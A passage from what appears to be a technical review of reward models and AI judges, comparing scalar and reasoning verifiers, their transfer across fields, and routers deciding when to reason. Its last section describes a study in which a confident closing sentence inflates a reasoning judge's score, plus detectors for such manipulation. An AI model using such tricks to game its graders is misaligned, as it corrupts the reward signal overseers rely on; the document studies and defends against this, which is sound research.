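|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, verdict first | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
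| Wu and colleagues, after rationale | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 20 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

On average, the extra data raised scores almost as much as the rationale did. At 4 billion parameters, Skywork averaged 81.4 percent and the reasoning judge 81.5 percent. Jiao and colleagues had suggested that scalar models plateau on tests that need reasoning, because one with 70 billion parameters got only 70.9 percent on RM-Bench. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model gets 81.6 percent on that test, so at least part of the plateau was due to the training data.

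Reasoning leads clearly on RM-Bench, by 5.6 points. Skywork's one-point lead on JudgeBench amounts to three or four pairs. Skywork's lead on RewardBench is statistically stronger but harder to interpret, because many of the benchmark's correct mathematics answers put the final result in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the words "# Answer". Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues consider RewardBench unsuitable for comparing strong reward models.

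More training data can therefore replace much of the benefit of reasoning on public benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Twenty million annotations cover so many kinds of prompt and answer that the benchmarks may no longer differ much from the training data. The result is useful to anyone whose inputs resemble something in the collection, but it doesn't show that a scalar model can judge answers accurately in a field where nobody has collected labels. The reasoning judge, by contrast, improved in logic with little or no logic training data.

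The figure of 20,000 examples also understates how much training the reasoning judge received. Qwen3's developers had already trained the model to reason, which the table doesn't count, and GRPO then adapted that ability to judging. Skywork started from the same family of models but could use Qwen3's knowledge only within a single pass.

More training data doesn't always improve a scalar model, either. Wang and colleagues' scalar model scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench after training on about 8,000 comparisons in other languages, but 78.5 percent after training on the full set of 40,000. In this case, the choice of examples mattered as much as the switch to a reasoning judge.

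A scalar model needs its annotations only once and then scores an answer almost instantly, whereas a reasoning judge takes extra time whenever it writes a rationale. Wu and colleagues' larger judge takes about 0.12 seconds for a first-token verdict and 27 seconds for one with a rationale. They reduce the average time by keeping the first-token verdict when the judge's confidence is high and generating a rationale only when it is low. Across the three benchmarks, 39 percent of inputs skipped the rationale with no loss of average accuracy. On JudgeBench, the hardest of the three, only 8 percent skipped it.

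## Verifiers trained on mathematics and used in other fields

Checked solutions are much easier to collect in mathematics than in most other subjects, so it would be useful to train a verifier on mathematics and then use it on physics, code or law. Wu and colleagues' judge gained most from its rationales in logic, where it had few or no labels, which is some reason to think that reasoning helps with this kind of transfer. But verifiers that transfer well to other fields also tend to differ in how much data they trained on, how varied it was, and whether they can see the correct answer.

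### Scoring every step or only the outcome

An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model, gives a whole solution one score. It learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer was right. A step verifier, or process reward model, scores each step and learns from a label for each one. Either can be a scalar model or a reasoning judge. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning verifier went through solutions line by line in its rationales, but it was an outcome verifier because it trained on labels for whole solutions and gave a single verdict.

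A scalar step verifier also needs a rule for combining its scores. If four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, the solution gets 0.40 if the rule takes the lowest score, 0.34 if it multiplies all four, and 0.90 if it uses only the last.

Step labels are expensive. Human annotators can write them, a larger model can predict them, or a program can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Training usually leaves out the steps after the first wrong one, on the assumption that they are wrong too.

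### A mathematics verifier on physics and code

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used very little data to train ThinkPRM, a verifier that reasons about each step of a solution. They started from models that could already reason at length, mainly R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 or 14 billion parameters. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset with human step labels. Khalifa and colleagues kept 1,000 critiques whose verdict on every step matched the human label, which gave them about 8,000 step labels.

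The scalar step verifier in their comparison had the same base model as the other verifier but trained on 88 times as many step labels, all 712,000 in PRM800K. Both verifiers then chose among solutions in two fields that neither had trained on, physics and programming. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the solutions to the 86 physics questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B wrote the solutions to 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

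ThinkPRM was ahead of the scalar verifier by 8 percent in physics and 4.5 percent in code. If these are percentage points, the leads are about seven physics questions and nine programming problems. A score on the 86 physics questions has a standard error of about 5 points, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because both verifiers judged the same questions. The physics lead also seems to come from the largest test, with 32 solutions per question, where the scalar verifier's accuracy fell sharply. A second scalar verifier, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of mathematics, also did poorly on the programming problems.

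ThinkPRM used far more computation than the scalar verifier, which only has to read each solution once. ThinkPRM could write up to 8,192 tokens about each solution and typically wrote 1,000 to 5,000 on mathematics. At that length, checking 32 solutions takes 32,000 to 160,000 tokens. In these tests it wrote only one rationale per solution, so it did not need voting.

Output format may be less of a problem here than in most comparisons with scalar models. Khalifa and colleagues describe such verifiers in general as using an added output layer, but they report in an appendix that they trained this one to predict a "+" or "−" token for each step, which would make it close to a verdict-token judge.

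### Too much mathematics

The difference in training data is harder to dismiss, because training on less mathematics may have helped ThinkPRM in other fields. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 critiques instead of 1,000, it improved on mathematics but got worse on the out-of-domain tasks. If the additional mathematics caused that decline, it could also have hurt the scalar verifier, which was trained on the whole dataset.

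Khalifa and colleagues trained scalar verifiers on smaller datasets, starting at 1,000 examples, but they report that comparison only for mathematics. Testing those verifiers on physics and code would help separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of specialising. The count of 8,000 labels also leaves out what ThinkPRM learned from the text of QwQ-32B-Preview's critiques.

Fine-tuning may have taught ThinkPRM little about mathematics. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which balances wrongly accepted solutions against wrongly rejected ones, from 72.8 to 87.3 on one set of olympiad-level problems and from 67.8 to 85.7 on another. But before fine-tuning, 13 and 19 percent of the model's outputs were unusable, often because it repeated itself or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. Afterwards, only about 2 percent were. A good part of the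 improvement therefore probably came from learning to finish the check and state a verdict, which is equally useful in physics. If so, ThinkPRM did well in other fields because the base model could already reason about them and a small amount of training left that ability intact.

A scalar verifier built on the same model can't use this ability in the same way, so the rationale may still be essential. But the experiment compares a lightly trained reasoning verifier with a heavily trained scalar one, so it doesn't show how much of the margin comes from reasoning. It does support choosing the reasoning verifier when only mathematics labels are available.

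### Four verifiers in fourteen fields

ThinkPRM also leaves open whether a reasoning verifier should judge every step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four types of verifier in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. Two were scalar and two were reasoning verifiers, with one of each judging steps and the other judging outcomes. (These are not the Lee and colleagues who built LatentRM.) Within each comparison, all four verifiers had the same base model.

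The verifiers for mathematics were trained on PRM800K. The wider comparison used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question and 14 subject categories, including law, health, history and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 training questions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps. QwQ-32B wrote the rationales for both reasoning verifiers. In these tests, each reasoning verifier averaged its scores over 10 rationales per solution.

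| Training data | Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Reasoning outcome, reasoning step, scalar step, scalar outcome |
| 14 fields | The same 14 fields | Reasoning outcome, the two scalar verifiers about level, reasoning step |
| 14 fields | Medical and legal exams | Reasoning outcome, reasoning step, the two scalar verifiers |

The first row shows how the verifiers ranked at choosing among solutions, where the reasoning outcome verifier had a slight lead. In the last row, it beat the reasoning step verifier on one model's solutions and was about level with it on another's. It also came first on GPQA-Diamond after training on the 14 fields.

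The medical and legal exams, MedQA and LEXam, are new datasets in fields the training data already covered, with 456 questions on health and 500 on law. No verifier in the study was trained only on mathematics and then used to judge another subject, so ThinkPRM is the more direct test of that shift.

The reasoning step verifier, which follows ThinkPRM's design, came last on the 14 fields it was trained on but beat both scalar verifiers on the medical and legal exams. This is some evidence that rationales help more when the data is less familiar. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that the scalar verifiers needed more training data in medicine and law.

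They base this on another experiment, which trained each verifier on one MMLU-Pro field at a time and tested it on the same field. Some of the training sets were small, with only 81 questions in history, for example. Both scalar verifiers did much worse than when they had trained on all 14 fields, while the reasoning verifiers lost only a little and sometimes improved. Data from other fields therefore seems to give scalar verifiers something that reasoning verifiers already have from their base models. But because training and testing used the same field, the experiment measures how much data a verifier needs rather than how well it transfers. Training on 13 fields and testing on the fourteenth would be a stronger test of transfer.

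The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning. The reasoning verifiers also learned from QwQ-32B's text and averaged over 10 rationales, and Lee and colleagues didn't train a verdict-token verifier on the same data.

### Why judging every step can hurt

Lee and colleagues give three main reasons why judging every step worked badly outside mathematics. The simplest is that errors add up over a long solution, as they would for any judge that checks line by line. Suppose u₁, …, u_T are the true probabilities that each of T steps is right, given that the earlier ones are. The whole solution is then right with probability u₁ × … × u_T, and a step verifier multiplies its own estimates of these numbers. After taking logarithms, the error in the final score is the sum of the errors at each step. Lee and colleagues prove that

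average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2γ) · T,

where σ² is the least variance of the error at any step and γ limits how far errors at different steps cancel out. With σ² = 0.04 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.08 for four steps and 0.32 for sixteen. The score is then typically wrong by a factor of at least 1.3 for the shorter solution and 1.8 for the longer one. A reasoning step verifier does worse still, because sampling its rationale adds further variance at each step.

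For outcome verifiers, they prove a bound that doesn't depend on solution length, T. But they assume that the variance of an outcome verifier's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, so the theorem doesn't explain why outcome verifiers should cope better with long solutions. The experiments are better evidence of this advantage. As solutions got longer, the F1 scores of both step verifiers fell considerably compared with those of the outcome verifiers. Across the 14 fields, the reasoning step verifier's improvement over a simple majority vote had a correlation of −0.608 with the average number of steps. For the scalar step verifier, the correlation was only −0.058.

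The second reason is that a solution can recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3 percent of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Step verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. Rejecting such a solution is arguably correct, since one of its steps is wrong. The rejection is a failure only if the user cares just about the final answer, as in best-of-N selection.

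The outcome verifiers' performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the verifiers had been using the steps, not just recognising correct answers.

The third reason is that the reasoning step verifier was trained on shorter solutions than it was tested on. A rationale stayed in its training data only if the step verdicts matched the labels up to the first error. If each verdict matches with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a rationale survives this filter 66 percent of the time for a four-step solution and 28 percent for a twelve-step one. The filter therefore removed mostly long solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch in length between training and test solutions with the Wasserstein distance, the average change in length needed to turn one set of lengths into the other. It was 3.08 for the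 reasoning step verifier and 0.53 for the reasoning outcome verifier. Fields with a larger mismatch also tended to show less improvement from the reasoning step verifier.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash and relaxing the filter both kept more of the data, but neither reduced the mismatch much or improved the verifier. Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain the result. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted the step labels in mathematics, the scalar step verifier got much worse, but the reasoning step verifier was fairly robust.

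In these results, verifiers that wrote out their reasoning didn't always generalise better than those that didn't. The reasoning step verifier wrote 10 rationales per solution and still did worse than both scalar models on the 14 fields. But the results don't show that less reasoning is better, because the best verifier, the reasoning outcome verifier, probably wrote the most. It took 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.031 for the step verifier and 0.0005 for the scalar models. Its prompt also called for a step-by-step check, but it could continue past an error and revise its judgement, whereas the step verifier had learned to stop at the first error.

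### A one-word verdict with the answer in view

A verifier can also transfer well without writing any reasoning. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model to provide rewards in fields such as medicine, economics and education. They report that their approach "generalizes strongly to seven out-of-distribution benchmarks". A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with these rewards beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 percent. That figure measures how well the two models answer questions, so it is only weak evidence of the verifier's accuracy.

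In the 2025 version of the paper, Su and colleagues give the verifier the question, the last step of the policy's response and a reference answer. They prompt it to output "YES" or "NO" with no explanation. The reward is either the verdict or the probability of the verdict token. So although the verifier is a generative model, it works as a verdict-token judge.

The reference answer makes the verifier's task much easier. If a question asks which deficiency causes scurvy, the reference is "vitamin C" and the policy answers "lack of ascorbic acid", the verifier only has to check that the two answers mean the same thing. Without the reference, it would have to determine the cause of scurvy itself. Comparing two short answers is also much the same task in law as in chemistry, so a verifier that has learned to do it in one field has less to learn in the next. Su and colleagues call it an open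 question whether such comparisons need detailed rationales.

The 2025 version tests two out-of-distribution datasets, and the results are policy accuracies in percent.

| Source of rewards | NaturalReasoning | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the answer by a fixed rule | 29.4 | 33.9 |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier | 39.8 | 44.0 |

Only the verifier was new to these datasets, because the policy trained on 30,000 examples from each. The alternative, a fixed rule, was also weak because it easily rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Su and colleagues didn't compare their verifier with a reasoning judge on these datasets, so a rationale might have improved the rewards further.

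Training data is another possible cause of the transfer. The verifier learned from 160,000 judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, half of them on school mathematics and half on college questions from at least 48 subjects. This training clearly helped on mathematics, where a policy reached 58.8 percent with an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.5 percent with the trained verifier and 62.7 percent with the 72-billion-parameter judge that had supplied the labels. All three could see the reference answers, so the references alone don't explain the difference. The 72-billion-parameter judge also graded the policies' final answers, which may slightly favour a verifier trained to imitate it, although its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

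An experimenter would have to train the same verifier with and without the reference answer, and test each version with and without a rationale, to measure the effect of the reference directly. Until someone does this, strong transfer by a reference-based verifier is poor evidence that written reasoning helps. Such a verifier is also no help in fields where nobody has written down the correct answers.

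## One model judging with its reasoning switched on and off

Most of the verifiers in the previous section differed in their training data as well as in whether they reasoned. A hybrid model avoids this problem because the user can switch its long reasoning on or off. Two groups have used Qwen3 models this way as judges, without training them to judge.

### What the switch holds fixed

Switching the reasoning off doesn't change the model's size, architecture or weights, so both versions of the judge have the same knowledge and the same exposure to the benchmark in pretraining. Both also give their verdict as text, and neither has judging labels that the other lacks, so the main difference between them is computation.

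The model's developers may also have trained one mode more thoroughly than the other. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, giving each mode one stage of training roughly halved the reasoning mode's lead.

The "off" mode doesn't switch reasoning off completely. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with reasoning on, writing 11,394 tokens on average. With reasoning off, it solved 24 percent but still wrote 4,062 tokens. The judges below also wrote a brief comparison of the two answers in "off" mode, so these experiments test long reasoning against short explanations. Wu and colleagues' judge, by contrast, could give its verdict in the first token. The difference between "on" and "off" may therefore understate what a judge gains from writing any reasoning at all.

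### Small judges on RewardBench

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, showing each pair of answers in both orders. To see whether a method that used less computation could replace reasoning, they also tried helping the non-reasoning mode with three to seven labelled examples, a rubric (a written list of criteria for that part of the benchmark), a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a combination of several verdicts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent, and its computation relative to the plain non-reasoning judge.

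| Judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Off, several verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Off, seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Off, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Off, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
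| On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes, more than any form of help given to the non-reasoning mode. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, accuracy at 1.7 billion parameters rose by 21.1 points on reasoning prompts and 13.5 on harder chat, and at 4 billion the two gains were nearly equal. These results don't support their claim that the largest gap was consistently in harder chat.

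The "several verdicts" row helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of extra computation. Combining several short judgements tripled the computation and added 0.9 points, while one long judgement used less than twice the computation and added 10.5, so extra computation alone evidently isn't enough. This doesn't fully settle the question, because the repeated judge used most of its extra computation to reread the same input. The reasoning judge wrote 3.6 to 7.3 times as much text as the plain judge, depending on the section, so it still had more text in which to work out its answer.

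Safety is the exception. Reasoning added 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5 points at the three sizes, and at 4 billion parameters the examples, the rubric and the reference answer each helped more. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on applying a specific policy, which a rubric spells out. That makes sense, but their rubrics also supplied much of the answer. The one for dangerous requests opens by stating that the correct behaviour is to refuse, which is most of what the judge had to decide. Writing such a rubric requires knowing in advance which requests to refuse. The results also don't include a judge that used both a rubric and reasoning.

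The smallest model shows that a model needs some existing ability for reasoning to help. Turning reasoning on raised its score from 64.0 to 83.0 percent on chat and from 51.5 to 70.3 percent on reasoning prompts, but with reasoning on it did no better than guessing on harder chat (46.6 percent) and safety (48.1 percent).

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers or adding a sentence saying that 90 percent of people preferred one of them. Averaged over six such tests, consistency was about 91 percent with reasoning and 85 percent without. Part of this gain probably follows from higher accuracy, since a judge that can tell which answer is right is less likely to change its verdict. When the order was swapped, switching reasoning on raised consistency on reasoning prompts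 from 76.4 to 96.4 percent, almost exactly matching the rise in accuracy, while consistency in ordinary chat stayed at 95.3 percent.

The last experiment used a sample of M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench in 23 languages. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 75.6 to 84.5 percent. The gain was 20.3 points on reasoning prompts and 10.9 on harder chat, with no gain on ordinary chat. Accuracy improved in every language, from 4.8 points in simplified Chinese to 13.1 in Persian, where the judge had been weakest without reasoning. The results give little sign that reasoning helps more in less familiar languages. The large gain in Persian fits that idea, but traditional Chinese gained 10.3 points, and the average gain across languages was slightly smaller than in the English experiment.

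### Where the gains stop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free* and were less enthusiastic about reasoning. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained the Gemma verifiers.) They tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 as well as the original RewardBench. Both modes used the same sampling temperature and almost the same prompt, which asked for "a short explanation" with reasoning off and "an explanation" with it on.

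| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Gain | Tokens, on relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.3 | about 19 times |
| 4 billion | 82.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | about 6 times |
| 8 billion | 82.2 | 87.9 | 5.7 | about 6 times |

Zhang and colleagues plot the gains by category but don't give exact values. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, while results in safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. Wu and colleagues' trained judge showed a similar pattern on JudgeBench.

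One published example shows how reasoning helps in mathematics. The two answers give different values for a count that should be ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8, where the brackets mean rounding down. With reasoning off, the judge chose the second answer for its more detailed explanation, although that answer miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning on, it did the calculation and chose the first.

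In another example, reasoning led the judge to the wrong answer. A multiple-choice question about a physical examination included the option of testing vibration sense with a 128 Hz tuning fork. With reasoning off, the judge correctly preferred the second answer, which chose a different option, D. With reasoning on, it faulted that answer for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, concluded that the question was mainly about vibration sense, and preferred the first answer, which chose the tuning fork.

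Zhang and colleagues present this as a case where reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations. The complaint about frequencies fits that description, but the judge also treated the wrong option as correct. The non-reasoning judge's justification was weak too. It counted three options as right and preferred the second answer partly because the user had wanted a single choice.

Other experiments with this switch found no benefit on some tasks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a small reasoning budget did not make any of the Gemini, Claude or GPT models tested better at recognising malicious prompts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and Qwen3-32B evaluate sources. Impossible statistics influenced them about as much as valid ones, with reasoning on or off. Presumably the models didn't check in either mode whether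 the numbers were possible.

Reasoning seems to help when the judge knows enough to check something in the answer, which isn't true of every technical question. The harder chat section of RewardBench contains many pairs in which one answer reads well but does a slightly different task from the one requested. A judge can catch this by comparing the answer with the instruction, which may be why the 4-billion-parameter model gained 18.7 points there. Many JudgeBench questions test recall of technical facts, which often leaves no step to check. For matters of taste, *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* reports that some evaluators suit structured reasoning while others are cheaper or better for writing and roleplay.

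### Why the conclusions differ

Jayarao and colleagues say reasoning offers clear advantages for little extra computation, while Zhang and colleagues advise using it selectively because it takes a lot of computation. Much of this disagreement comes from how they measure computation. Jayarao and colleagues estimate all the arithmetic operations, including those needed to read the prompt and the two answers, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. Reading takes the same amount of computation in both modes and makes up most of the non-reasoning judge's total, so counting it makes the relative difference between the modes smaller.

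For the 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning prompts, the total rises 2.45-fold, but the part used for writing rises 7.3-fold. Zhang and colleagues count tokens and find an average ratio of about 6 for the same model, so the two sets of measurements are fairly close. Token counts are probably the better guide to waiting time, because a model can read its whole input in parallel but must write one token at a time.

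The test material differs too. Reasoning helps a great deal in RewardBench's harder chat section and its reasoning section, which are two of the four sections in its average. Half of the JudgeBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues used are knowledge questions, and more than half of their RewardBench 2 pairs test safety or staying on topic. Their largest model also scored higher without reasoning, so it had less room to improve.

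The two groups also ask different practical questions, with the first comparing reasoning to other ways of improving every judgement and the second asking which judgements need it. Jayarao and colleagues themselves suggest quick verdicts for easy pairs and reasoning for hard ones, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles imply.

### From solving problems to judging answers

Neither group trained its judges, so there is no judging training data to compare the test inputs with. The experiments instead test whether reasoning learned from solving problems generalises to judging. Zhang and colleagues point out that leading open models typically learn to reason on problems with checkable answers, and that their developers don't explicitly train them to judge.

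However, the subjects being judged are often the same as those in the reasoning training. A model trained to reason about mathematics and code gained most when it judged mathematics and code, and it may have solved each problem again and compared the results. There is good evidence that reasoning transfers to a new task, but much weaker evidence that it transfers to new subjects, since the gains in safety and knowledge were small. The gain on harder chat is the best sign of wider transfer.

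The model also wasn't fine-tuned to judge in either mode, so the experiments can't show whether reasoning helps a fine-tuned judge stay accurate on inputs unlike its training data. Mahan and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues tried to measure this.

### A router that prepares for the worst case

If reasoning helps on some pairs and wastes tokens on others, a judge needs a way to decide when to use it. Asking the model didn't work for Zhang and colleagues, whose Qwen3 judges answered that they needed their reasoning mode more than 99 percent of the time.

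They instead trained a router, a small neural network that reads a numerical representation of the prompt and both answers and decides which mode to use. Their method, RACER, prepares for distribution shift by considering every distribution q that is close to the training data p. The router π has to

maximise the lowest accuracy over all q, while keeping the highest average cost over all q at or below C,

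where q must satisfy KL(q‖p) ≤ δ. A verdict without reasoning costs 1, C is the budget, and δ sets how large a shift to prepare for.

The worst case for accuracy gives more weight to pairs that the judge gets wrong. In practice, each pair's weight is proportional to exp((r̄ − r)/τ), where r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average. A smaller τ gives wrong verdicts more weight. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict weighs 2.72 times as much as a right one, so if the judge is wrong on 20 percent of pairs, those pairs make up 40 percent of the reweighted data. When the router calculates its cost, a similar formula gives more weight to expensive pairs.

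For a training pair, the ideal odds of switching reasoning on are

exp{[w · (r₁ − r₀) − λ · v · (c₁ − c₀)] / β}.

Here r₁ and r₀ are 1 or 0 depending on whether the judge is right with and without reasoning, and c₁ and c₀ are the amounts of computation used in each mode. The weights w and v come from the worst cases for accuracy and computation, λ sets the penalty on computation, and β controls how random the decision is. If both modes are right, r₁ − r₀ is zero and reasoning only adds computation. If only the reasoning mode is right, the router should use it unless the penalty is too high. Training raises λ when the router exceeds its computation budget and lowers it when the router is under budget. On a new pair, r₁ and r₀ are unknown, so the network has to estimate them from similar training pairs.

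This definition of shift is narrow, because every q in the calculation consists of the training pairs in different proportions and can't contain a kind of pair that the training data lacks. RACER can account for an increase in hard mathematics only if the training data already includes some. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure converges to a unique best router, but this concerns training and doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data.

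### How the router did under shift

In the first test, Zhang and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter judge and a budget of 2. They trained each router on one of two datasets and tested it on a third, OffsetBias, where reasoning used 4.7 times as much compute as a direct verdict.

On Magpie Ultra, the first training set, judging with reasoning used 11.2 times as much of the budget as judging without it, so a router with a budget of 2 could reason on only about 10 percent of pairs. Reasoning on the same share of OffsetBias pairs would use only about 1.4 of that budget. All the routers stayed within budget in this test, and the version designed for the worst case in accuracy was the most accurate.

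The other training set, WildGuardMix, had the opposite problem. Reasoning there took only 3.4 times as much compute as a direct verdict, so a router could use it on about 42 percent of pairs within its compute budget. Reasoning at the same rate on OffsetBias would take about 2.5 times as much compute as direct verdicts alone, well over that budget. The version designed for worst-case compute use stayed within budget but was less accurate than routers without this protection. Users therefore need some idea of whether future inputs will take more or less compute before they choose a version, and they may not have one for an unfamiliar source.

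The second test was closer to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues trained the routers on 40,000 pairs, half general and half mathematics or code, and tested them on the three judging benchmarks. With a budget of 4, RACER averaged 72.2, 85.8 and 90.0 percent accuracy for the three sizes of judge. These averages were about one point higher than those of the best of three existing routers at the two larger sizes, and 0.6 points higher at the smallest.

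Routing can score higher than always reasoning, because reasoning sometimes replaces a right verdict with a wrong one. In a further experiment with a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one trained to reason and one not, always reasoning scored 79.9 percent at a cost of 4.1, while RACER scored 80.4 percent at a cost of 2.5.

These results show that a learned rule for when to reason can work on new benchmarks, but they provide little evidence about the worst-case part of the method. Zhang and colleagues switched off the protection against rising compute use for the Qwen3 benchmark test, and didn't compare RACER on that test with the same router trained without protection. The router had also already seen the kinds of pairs on which reasoning helps most, because its training data contained so much mathematics and code.

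### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own uncertainty, instead of a trained router, to decide when to reason. Its system, E-GRM, first generates five quick answers. If at least four agree, it returns the common answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. Disagreement or another sign of uncertainty can also trigger a call to a stronger judge, as in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

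On the MATH dataset, 58 percent of problems needed only quick answers. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 78.4 percent in 2.2 seconds per problem, compared with 75.2 percent in 3.4 seconds when it always reasoned. It took about 35 percent less time and used about 33 percent less computation. In their text, Xue and colleagues claim reductions of 62 and 49 percent, which their results table doesn't support.

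They also tested the system on 500 other problems in arithmetic, logic and science. It scored 78.4 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for always reasoning and 70.5 percent for a rule that looked for words such as "calculate". The 78.4 percent figure appears a third time, for the 7-billion-parameter version on MATH. This may be a coincidence, but it's a reason to wait for a replication.

All of these tests involve solving problems, where agreement means more than it does when a judge has only two options. Five guesses at the answer to a mathematics problem will rarely match. If a judge chooses between A and B at random, at least four of its five verdicts will agree 37.5 percent of the time. In those cases, E-GRM would skip the reasoning even though the verdicts were random.

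E-GRM does well on the judging benchmarks, with the 32-billion-parameter version scoring 79.2 percent on RM-Bench, but Xue and colleagues don't compare it there with a version that always reasons. They also don't test the trigger separately under distribution shift. The trigger could fail if the judge is consistently wrong about some unfamiliar kind of input, because its quick answers would agree and it would never start to reason. They acknowledge that the agreement threshold may need recalibrating in specialised fields, which requires labelled examples from those fields.

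## When surface features of an answer are changed

Answers from an unfamiliar source may have much the same content as a judge's training data but use different words, more formatting or a more confident tone. One way to test how these differences affect a judge's scores is to change an answer's surface features but not its substance, then score both versions. The shift in score is r(x, y′) − r(x, y), where y′ is the altered answer. This shift is often divided by the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Another way is to reword both answers in a pair and check whether the judge still ranks them correctly. The ideal shift isn't always zero, since padding can make an answer worse, but a change that adds nothing useful shouldn't raise the score.

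### A confident closing sentence

*Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* (ICML 2026) applies this test to a scalar model, a verdict-token judge that gives its score directly, and a reasoning judge that works through a rubric first. The researchers trained all three on the same critiques of UltraFeedback answers, then altered a language model's answers in six ways. Five alterations lowered all three evaluators' scores. The sixth, adding one confident sentence at the end, raised the reasoning judge's score by 0.20 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30) and left the scalar model's score unchanged. The verdict-token judge's score didn't rise either, so producing the score as text doesn't by itself explain the effect.

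If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations moves an average answer to the 58th percentile. Of two equally good answers, the one with the added sentence would win about 56 percent of the time. The interval is far enough from zero that chance variation between answers probably doesn't explain the shift, even though it was one of 18 combinations of alteration and evaluator. But such an interval normally covers variation between answers, not between training runs, so a second reasoning judge trained on the same data might not have the same weakness.

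The researchers conclude that written reasoning makes the reward signal less resistant to simple manipulation, but one small effect out of six is weak support for such a general claim. The study is also probably a workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. Its page names no workshop, but its web address has the form ICML uses for workshops and side events. The main-conference papers listed in *icml 2026*, a public dataset of the conference's papers, have addresses in a different form.

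The researchers also asked the reasoning judge whether each answer was an attempt to game its score. This check raised the scores of manipulated answers by 0.25 points and those of genuine answers by 0.21. One manipulated answer rose from 8.54 to 8.79. The two increases differ by only 0.04 points, so the check did not help, but it probably did no harm.

A separate classifier, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on about 1,400 examples, detected the manipulation easily. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.973. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine answers, the classifier caught 94.6 percent of the manipulated ones.

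The reasoning judge's own score had an AUROC of 0.420 as a detector of manipulated answers. This adds little to the finding that manipulated answers score 0.20 standard deviations higher, which already implies an AUROC of about 0.44 if low scores count as suspicious. The classifier also had the advantage of training on this manipulation, and it might well miss a new one.

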